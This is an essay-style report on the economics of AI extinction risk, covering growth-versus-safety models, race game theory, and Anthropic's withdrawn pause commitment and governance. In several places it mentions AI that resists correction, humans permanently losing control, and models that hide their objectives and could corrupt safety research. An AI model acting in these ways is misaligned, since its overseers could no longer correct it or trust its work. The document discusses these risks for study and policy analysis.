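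Solar panels and batteries have since made the climate problem more like the ozone problem for electricity and cars, though not yet for cement or long flights. Like CFCs, advanced AI has few leading producers. But DuPont came to favor the CFC ban because it had a less risky substitute that could earn as much, and AI developers have no such substitute for a more capable model.

The trade rules mattered because they removed the advantage of staying out. The Paris Agreement has nothing similar, so a country that ignores it keeps its export markets. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed that countries that agree on a carbon price put a small tariff on all imports from those that don't. In his simulations this was enough to hold a large club together at $25 a tonne, though not at much higher prices. Since January 2026, the EU has taken a step in this direction by charging importers of steel,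 cement and a few other goods for the carbon emitted in making them. This is harder to enforce than the CFC rules were, because an inspector can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell from a steel bar how much carbon was emitted in making it.

Scientists can also sample the air to catch countries that break the ozone rules. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and a year later others traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen sharply. Some regions still have few monitoring stations. In November 2026 governments discussed adding more there but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

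## Whether economic growth makes extinction more or less likely

The debate between degrowth and green growth is about damage that people would survive. Extinction would also destroy everything that growth might have brought later, so economists who study it ask whether a growing economy lasts longer than a stagnant one.

They treat human welfare as a stream of consumption that stops for good at extinction:

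welfare = ∫ e^(−ρt) S(t) u(C(t)) dt

Here C(t) is consumption in year t, u converts consumption into wellbeing, and S(t) is the chance that humanity survives to year t. The discount rate, ρ, makes later years count for less. S(t) depends on the hazard rate, δ, which is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year if none has happened before. At a constant hazard rate of 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years, and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough that its sum over all future years is finite.

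### Why growth might lead to safety

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, an AI investor who once worked at OpenAI, argued that anyone who cares about survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

"Existential Risk and Growth" begins with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology and nobody acts to reduce it. Humanity passes through each level once, and the risk it runs there is the hazard multiplied by the time it stays. Moving twice as fast halves the time and therefore the risk. If technology stops advancing, the hazard persists and eventually causes extinction. If some disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, the hazard might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

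This gives no reason to expect later technology to be safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can buy safety. Let A be the most that society could consume, which grows with technology. The planner lets people consume a share x of it and gives up the rest, for instance by paying for pandemic monitoring or banning a profitable but risky process. Consumption is then C = Ax, and the hazard is

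δ = δ̄ A^α x^β

where δ̄ sets the general level of danger, α is how strongly technology raises it, and β is how strongly restraint lowers it. They assume that β is larger than α, so that a society could reduce the hazard by holding consumption steady and spending all its growth on safety. Without that assumption, the only way to survive would be to let consumption shrink towards nothing.

Richer people buy more safety because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), for example, the Stanford economist Charles Jones values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or six times yearly consumption of $40,000. Under a common assumption about how quickly extra consumption loses its value, doubling that person's consumption would raise the value of a year of life to about $1 million.

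A poor society that follows this logic spends nothing on preventing extinction, and its hazard rises as technology advances. Once it is rich enough, it starts giving up consumption for safety, and the hazard falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this pattern the existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, which describes a similar rise and fall in pollution.

The risk falls fast enough for long-run survival only if extra consumption loses its value quickly. Economists measure how quickly with a number, γ. When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much wealth can raise wellbeing, so a rich society gains little from consuming more and would lose a great deal in a catastrophe. When γ is 1 or below, extra consumption stays valuable enough that even an ideal planner accepts too much risk, and catastrophe is eventually certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of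 1.5, which is within the usual range of estimates.

### A worked example

In their example, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 per cent a year. With α = 1, β = 2 and a discount rate of 2 per cent, the hazard rises for about 25 years, peaks at a little under 0.2 per cent and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65 per cent.

Suppose the world could jump ten years ahead in every technology at once. It would skip ten years of hazard, which add up to

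0.001 × (e^0.2 − 1) / 0.02 ≈ 0.011

The chance of survival would then be 65 × e^0.011, or about 65.7 per cent, so being given a decade of progress would add 0.7 percentage points. The gain is small because more than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak, when the hazard falls by only about 0.4 per cent a year.

Two centuries after the peak, the planner in the safe future would be giving up more than nine-tenths of what people could consume, though they would still consume over four times as much as at the peak. Governments have demanded sacrifices on that scale only in major wars, if ever. The model doesn't support a case against regulation, because growth helps largely by leading to severe regulation sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves distance the model from Andreessen's manifesto.

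### When faster growth is more dangerous

The result also depends on protective technologies speeding up along with all the others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard equals A/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is time, so protection improves over time at a pace that growth doesn't affect. Humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely if technology grows roughly with the square root of time, but no chance if it grows with time to the power 1.5. In the terms of Leigh's lecture, dangerous capability speeds up in this example while defensive capacity keeps its old pace.

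In the main model, the hazard comes from technologies that already exist, but inventing new ones may also be dangerous. If each new technology carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives, the speed of invention doesn't change the total risk, and stopping altogether is safest. If running many risky experiments at once makes each of them more dangerous, faster growth adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a revision of their paper, still conclude that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". But in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, they acknowledge that the safest rate can be finite, so growth can be too fast as well as too slow.

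Advanced AI seems to carry both dangers. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of keeping a model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down reduces the second danger only if people use the extra time to learn how to make the next model safe. In Gan's scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to outclassing top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that humans permanently lose control. If developers put all their computing power into safety research before making the same advance, the risk is 8 per cent.

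The 75 per cent figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 8 per cent depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. Still, the scenario is a fair challenge to Trammell and Aschenbrenner. They ask what happens when everything moves faster, but the practical proposal is to hold back one technology while its safeguards catch up.

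### How much risk is growth worth?

Jones's 2023 paper assumes that AI would raise growth to 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, at a yearly risk of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

growth rate ≥ yearly risk × value of a year of life

where the last term is a multiple of yearly consumption, six at present. With a 1 per cent risk, the right-hand side is 6 per cent, so society should go ahead. As people grow richer, the value of a year of life rises, and they should stop when it reaches ten. How long that takes depends on γ.

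| γ | Years of AI growth worth having | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the right-hand side starts at 12 per cent and society should stop at once, whichever row applies. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody could tell them apart in practice. Such a small difference changes the recommended policy from forty years of growth to none, so the recommendation offers little guidance.

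Jones finds that large risks can be worth taking if AI cures diseases and so lengthens lives, even for a society that cares about the distant future. Unlike extra consumption, extra years of life don't lose value as people get richer. This supports Andreessen's argument that delay leads to deaths, but the argument applies only to cures that safer, slower development would not have found in time.

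Growiec and Prettner reach a more cautious conclusion about transformative AI (TAI), which would do every economically valuable task better than people can. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reported that in some cases a representative person "would prefer not to develop TAI at all". In the revised paper, Growiec and Prettner (2026) explain that this can happen when nobody can reduce the extinction risk to zero. The promised abundance can outweigh the risk only if wellbeing has no ceiling.

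Their estimate of the danger multiplies the chances of several events. Let p₁ be the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ that it then takes over the main decisions, p₃ that its goals conflict with human flourishing, and p₄ that goals which started out good later go wrong and the AI resists correction. Then

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four at one half gives 19 per cent. Growiec and Prettner offer such numbers as illustrations, not forecasts.

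They also doubt that people could have the explosive growth without the takeover. If managers and officials still approve the important decisions, the economy can grow only as fast as they can make them. Firms that insist on human approval would lose to firms that don't, so competition pushes everyone towards handing decisions over to AI. If this is right, the largest gains come with the largest dangers, and a society that kept people in charge would grow more slowly.

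Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimism and Growiec and Prettner's caution both assume that wellbeing has an upper limit. If it does, a rich society will eventually spend what it takes to survive, but it also has little to gain from risking its survival to become richer.

### How much safety is worth buying

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American government agencies place on a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over 10 to 20 years, that sum would justify spending 5 to 10 per cent of GDP annually if the spending removed the whole risk.

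Jones makes assumptions about how well safety spending works. His baseline has a 1 per cent risk of extinction within about a decade. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. In this case, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Because these inputs are guesses, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values, and the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. Both figures count only people now alive. Giving weight to one future generation the size of the present one raises the baseline figure from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

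The results varied widely around the average. In about a third of the simulations the best amount to spend was zero, either because the risk was tiny or because spending hardly reduced it. In 65 per cent of them it was at least 1 per cent of GDP. The weakest input is the estimate of how much risk the spending would remove, because no record exists from which to calculate it. If spending a year's GDP removed only a tenth of the removable risk, the best amount in the baseline would drop to zero. It would also be hard to spend 8 per cent of GDP well on a field with few trained researchers.

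Actual spending is almost certainly far lower. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates what societies give up for safety, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of work that also prevents smaller disasters. A current figure for AI would depend heavily on whether it included safety work that also earns revenue. But even if the true total were a hundred times Ord's estimate, it would be about 3 per cent of that $310 billion.

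### If firms or short-sighted governments choose

All these calculations of the right amount assume a planner who weighs everyone's interests. Jones's 8 per cent is what a society ought to spend, but he gives no reason to think it will. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve is a prediction only if governments behave roughly like their planner. They admit this, and say that slowing technology would reduce total risk only if policy failed badly and for a long time.

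Jones estimates that, in his baseline case, the first dollar of safety spending saves about three dollars' worth of lives. A firm that pays the whole dollar but counts less than a third of the benefit will therefore spend nothing. A company's owners and staff are a tiny fraction of the people it puts at risk, so it has no financial reason to spend more on safety than customers, courts and regulators demand. Jones says that the labs' actions have "huge externalities", and he suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research.

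Jones uses American incomes and American values of life, so even a US government that cared only about living Americans would find spending to reduce AI risk worthwhile, unless foreign developers caused most of the danger. The Montreal Protocol was also worthwhile for the US when counting only the benefits to Americans. If the US government spends far less than Jones's estimate, the likely reasons are that officials doubt the risk, don't know what to spend the money on, or expect their successors to face the consequences.

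Short-sightedness alone does not refute Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument, because their planner can be quite impatient and still eventually spend on safety. But it does make survival less likely. If the discount rate in their example were 4 per cent instead of 2, safety spending would begin about twenty years later, and the chance of long-run survival would fall from 65 per cent to roughly 50.

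If nobody ever pays for safety, growth is harmful. The risk then rises without limit as technology advances, so catastrophe is certain and faster growth only brings it sooner. Starting from today's annual risk of 0.1 per cent, humanity would have an even chance of surviving 135 years with 2 per cent growth, but only 84 years with 4 per cent growth. A critic of capitalism who thinks firms will always block or evade safety rules should therefore want slower growth, and a defender who wants faster growth needs to explain who will make firms pay for safety.

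There is some evidence that societies give safety more priority as they get richer. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, notes that the share of research money going to health has risen for decades, as has the cost of complying with health, safety and environmental rules in the United States. But a patient who pays for a heart operation gets the benefit personally, whereas protection against extinction is a public good. The phase-out of CFCs is better evidence that rich societies will sometimes pay for public goods.

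A further problem is that wealth does not end rivalry. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 online discussion of the first version of Aschenbrenner's model, one commenter objected that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. The model's planner has no rivals, unlike real governments and AI companies. Jones, like Miller, thinks competition keeps the labs developing AI, and he told Gilson that each lab can also reason that it may be safer than the others.

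According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad separately objected that the early version attributed the danger to consumption, which people can cut back as they get richer, when the worst risks plausibly come from technology itself. The 2024 version addresses this objection by letting technology increase the hazard. It still assumes that spending can reduce the hazard faster than invention increases it, and people disagree about whether that is true for AI.

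### Is the pursuit of growth the danger?

Steady-state economists want an economy that stops expanding its use of people and materials. Dave Rollo, who works for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, an American campaign group, applies their case to AI in *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*. He calls the risk of extinction from AI "the apex of growth mania" and blames it on a growth imperative that took hold in the mid-twentieth century, when societies began to pursue growth for its own sake and assumed that the technology behind it was harmless. AI that replaces workers promises enormous returns, he argues, so companies race to build it without anyone's consent.

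Aschenbrenner had already answered this line of thought in general terms in *The Risks of Stagnation*, where he wrote that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". An economy that had stopped growing would still have nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and people would live with them indefinitely. Slow growth may not be enough either. With the numbers in the worked example, a society would be certain to destroy itself if its technology grew no faster than the fifth power of time, which is very fast at first but eventually slower than growth at any constant percentage rate.

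That reply is persuasive over thousands of years but much weaker over the next hundred. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over a century of stagnation is just under 10 per cent. The median estimate of the risk from AI in the survey of researchers was 5 or 10 per cent. Waiting 50 to 100 years would be about as risky as building advanced AI now, even if nobody used the time to make AI or anything else safer. If people did use it that way, waiting would be the better choice, unless AI built now would also remove most of the other dangers.

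Rollo's evidence supports a narrower policy than ending growth. He credits AI systems built for one task, such as reading medical scans, with enormous benefits, and distinguishes them from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across all kinds of thinking. Bloomington, Indiana, where he sits on the city council, passed a resolution on 10 June calling for a moratorium on artificial general intelligence. A country could adopt that moratorium and still grow at 2 per cent a year, as the United States did for a century and a half without such AI.

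## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was withdrawn

The moratorium that Bloomington's council called for would bind every developer at once. From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. It had more reason than most companies to keep that promise. Its founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If competition can weaken Anthropic's promise, it can probably weaken any other company's.

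### What Anthropic promised

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of conditional rules on which safeguards its more capable models needed. If a model could help someone make a dangerous biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to add stricter protection against misuse and theft of the model. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, because the models that would need them were still several generations away.

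Anthropic promised to pause if the protections weren't ready in time. It called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund on the blog of GovAI, a research institute, points out that the commitment always allowed exceptions. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help to stop. The second version, of October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, so the promise depended on how competitors behaved. Many people still thought it was binding, and Anthropic did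 not correct them.

### What the policy achieved

When it replaced the policy in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the policy had led its staff to build safeguards faster, because a launch depended on having the right ones. For instance, they developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic switched on the full set of ASL-3 protections in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost.

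OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted such policies. Legislators then drew on these policies for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for AI developers. They copied the duty to write and publish a safety policy more than the promise to stop. California requires large developers to follow their published policies but lets them change those policies if they explain why.

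Amodei thinks the market helped to spread good practice. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. He compares this "Race to the Top" to Adam Smith's invisible hand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of Anthropic, likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in. The mechanism also works only for practices that rivals can afford to copy, and a pause would cost them much more than a classifier.

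Even in these years Anthropic adjusted the rules as they began to constrain it. After the first year it admitted to small breaches, such as finishing some tests three days late and leaving out some standard techniques for testing what a model can do. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, explaining that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards. These were small changes with plausible reasons, but Anthropic had written the rules, judged whether it had followed them and amended them.

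### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but no longer promised to pause if it couldn't keep the risk acceptable. The policy now lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against theft by hostile states moved from Anthropic's own plans to the second list. In return, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months, with an overall judgment of how dangerous its models are, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding public goals.

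Anthropic gave several reasons for withdrawing the promise. The thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that a stronger model was available before they finished. Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and no single company could provide some of the protection it had planned for later models. The research organisation RAND had judged the highest level of security "currently not possible".

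The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could force a pause. Under one threshold, if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make a written case that it had the risks under control. On 10 February 2026 it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that crossing it was becoming hard to rule out. Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a much higher one, a model able to compress two years of AI progress into one. The timing looks bad, although Anthropic had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered similar ground.

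But the main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others, and the world might be less safe. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". This means Anthropic gave up the promise because it expected competitive pressure, before it had to choose between pausing and falling behind.

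### A simple model of the race

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to race towards a powerful AI system or wait. A company that races alone gains 12. If both race, they split the market and gain 5 each. If either company races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 100, which is an expected loss of 10 each. If both wait, neither gains or loses anything.

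If a company's rival waits, the company gets 12 − 10 = 2 by racing and 0 by waiting. If the rival races, the company gets 5 − 10 = −5 by racing and −10 by waiting, because it suffers the same risk without any of the sales. Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and get −5, though each would have preferred that both wait and get 0. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

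This assumes the danger is the same whether one company races or two. Suppose instead that each racer adds its own 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If both race, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent, and the expected loss is 19.

| What the companies do | Same danger however many race | Each racer adds its own danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0 each | 0 each |
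| One races | Racer 2, other −10 | Racer 2, other −10 |
| Both race | −5 each | −14 each |

With separate dangers, a company whose rival is racing now does better to wait, because −10 is better than −14. If the rival waits, racing is still the better choice. So one company will probably race while the other waits.

Which column fits AI depends on the source of the danger. If the first system to outclass people decides everything, rivals share a single danger, but if thieves could steal any company's model, or any company could lose control of one, each company adds a separate danger. Anthropic writes that the total risk depends on the actions of many developers, which is closer to the second column. Its argument for staying in the race therefore also depends on its research and example making its rivals safer. Nobody has measured these risks, but suppose Anthropic's own models added only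 2 per cent and a rival's risk would otherwise be 10 per cent. Anthropic would then have to bring the rival's risk down to about 8 per cent for the world to be no worse off than if it had stayed out.

### Two formal race models

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman gave the best-known version of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. Care slows a team down, but the winner's level of care equals the probability that its AI causes no disaster. The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the paper calls enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind whether it or a rival builds safe AI, and at 1 it minds losing as much as disaster.

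If everyone knows how far ahead the leader is, the leader can afford a level of care equal to

care = lead ÷ enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is measured on the same scale, so a lead of 1 is just enough to pay for complete care. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only 0.3 of the possible care, and disaster follows 70 per cent of the time. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead pays for twice as much care, and the chance of disaster drops to 40 per cent. Armstrong and his colleagues also found that more teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does better information about rivals' progress. Their result runs against Andreessen's view that several competing developers are safer than one, although it leaves out his worry about what a single winner would do with its power.

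A newer paper has a bleaker result. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a study that first appeared in December 2025, the economist David Tan considers two rivals who can each deploy human-level AI first or let the other do so. Let V be the value of the AI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each side if it isn't, and S the share of the value that goes to whoever comes second. Then

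leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected damage, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following when V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S)π), however large the damage. But the leader only breaks even when V reaches (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region, where each side deploys even though it expects a loss. If deployment costs 1, the chance of safety is 90 per cent and second place earns nothing, then damage of 100 produces a region from about 1.1 to about 12.2. Raising the damage to 1,000 moves the upper limit to about 112 but leaves the lower limit unchanged, so it deters neither side and widens the range in which both deploy at an expected loss.

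Tan's result depends on the rival being certain to deploy, because his players never compare leading with a world in which neither side deploys. If a catastrophe in the two-company example took 200 from each side instead of 100, a lone racer would get 12 − 20 = −8, so a company that trusted its rival to wait would wait too. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach this conclusion in their own model. Both companies can keep waiting if the danger is larger than the advantage of being first. They can also get stuck racing, since a company that expects its rival to race gets −15 by racing and −20 by waiting. Each side therefore needs good evidence of what the other is doing. Tan also assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, but American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and several sell models profitably to the same customers.

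Tan's account of good intentions is more convincing. If a company thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, it has an extra incentive to go first, equal to the damage, D, multiplied by the difference in safety. With damage of 100 and chances of safety of 90 and 80 per cent, this equals 10, ten times the cost of deployment in the earlier example. Such a company would deploy even if the product earned nothing. Tan names Anthropic as an example. Amodei denies that the Race to the Top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but his company's stated reason for dropping its promise to pause was that less careful developers would otherwise set the pace.

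Tan's players are "sovereign agents", and two state laboratories would face the same payoffs as two companies with shareholders. But the law can change those payoffs. In the first version of the two-company game, a charge of 6 on any company that raced would make waiting the better choice in every case. Requiring a lone winner to share its gains equally with the other company would do the same. Tan recommends both methods, through liability for unsafe deployment and an agreement to share the prize. A company could not be held liable after human extinction, but expecting to pay for smaller accidents would give it a reason to avoid large ones too. Either rule works only if it covers every competitor, and no government has authority over both American and Chinese companies.

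### What critics said, and what Anthropic changed

Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0. They thought a company that had promised to pause would face a public scandal if it released a dangerous model anyway, whereas one that admitted to high risk in a Risk Report and justified going ahead would attract much less attention. They worried that companies that had modelled their policies on Anthropic's would weaken them too, without adding anything in return. They also thought that if competition really made restraint impossible, Anthropic should have been lobbying harder for laws to bind everyone.

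They came to a more favourable view because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. It would either have fallen behind or used the exit, which would have required it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small. They preferred an honest account of what the company would do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, makes a similar point in Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the company had always been free to revise its commitments, but that people had easily got the impression that it was "binding [itself] to the mast". This is a fair defence of the new policy, but it defends the old one poorly because much of the credit Anthropic earned in 2023 came from that impression.

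Some of the softer commitments have worked. One goal in the Roadmap was to develop an internal method that could find ways around the classifiers as well as hundreds of outside testers combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had finished in October 2026. But Anthropic chose the goal, thought from the start that it would probably succeed, and judged the result itself.

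Version 3.0 does promise to delay, but only under conditions that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could greatly speed up AI research, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Armstrong and his colleagues would expect this of a leader with time to spare. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a rival merely introduces one better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will try to match it but won't necessarily delay.

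This leaves out the most dangerous case, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that case, Anthropic has no duty to wait. If it goes ahead partly because others are creating the same risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve the Risk Report, and the company must explain what it did to warn the public and press for regulation.

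Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 April it clarified that it could still pause when no rule required it to, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. Anthropic also gave the Trust power to demand outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. But version 3.4 guarantees a fully unredacted report to at least 200 employees, rather than to all ordinary staff as before. Anthropic still listed this version as current on 2 December 2026.

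### Whether a company's legal structure can protect its promises

If a promise is easy to rewrite, it matters who controls the people who can rewrite it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal power to fire Sam Altman in 2023, and Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on it. The board still couldn't keep him out, because almost all of OpenAI's value lay in staff who could leave for Microsoft. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

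Investors then pressed for a more ordinary structure. SoftBank, the Japanese investment company that led a $40 billion funding round in March 2025, could halve the amount if OpenAI didn't reorganise by the end of the year. OpenAI had planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped this plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 its business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and investors and staff the rest. The reorganisation also removed the old limit on investors' profits.

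The two attorneys general obtained some protection in return. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. The directors must consider only the company's mission on questions of safety. This protection is formally stronger than Anthropic's freedom to pause, and it exists because public officials insisted on it. But the Foundation's wealth now consists largely of OpenAI shares, and its board has nearly the same members as the company's.

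Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation from the start, with the stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware law lets its directors give up profit for that purpose but does little to make them do so, because only shareholders can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its public share sale, sets out who controls what.

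| Who | Power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters | None from that share, but they also own ordinary shares |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of that vote between them | Yes |
| Employees, through a special class | Vote on a few matters only | None from that class |
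| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Almost no votes | Yes |

Anthropic tells public investors that they will generally not affect the outcome of any vote, so those who want faster growth can't simply vote the directors out, as they could at most companies. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders remaining in the company that holds it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake.

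The Trust is less independent than the table suggests. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. He thinks it is a good body for overseeing a company but not AI safety. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. None is mainly known for work on AI safety. The Trust has never tried to stop the company from doing something profitable. If it did, staff could leave and Amazon and Google could withhold computing power, and the Trust might lose, as OpenAI's board did.

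### What Anthropic told investors

In its prospectus, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells. Claude does a growing share of the company's coding and research, including safety research, so a model with bad aims could corrupt the work meant to detect those aims. Anthropic also warns that its models have become better at hiding their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

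Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. By his account, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. As of October, it had committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, so a long pause could leave it with too little revenue to pay for it. Investors still bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares at $83 each on 19 November, which the Associated Press called the biggest such sale ever.

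### When companies have accepted a cost

Despite competition, Anthropic has kept at least one limit on the use of its models that lost it customers. Early in 2026 it refused to let the US government use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the label in September. These penalties came from the government rather than a competitor.

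Moonshot, a Chinese company, made a smaller sacrifice. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web, this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The sacrifice was modest, since the previous model had scored 33 per cent and the new one still led its open rivals on a general index in December. But Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, and users can remove many safeguards added after training more easily than they can restore knowledge the model never learned. No rival had promised to remove such material from its own training data.

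Anthropic's most costly act of restraint came nine months after it dropped the promise. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to better protect it against theft and improve its alignment. The company might wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. He said no accident had forced the decision. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

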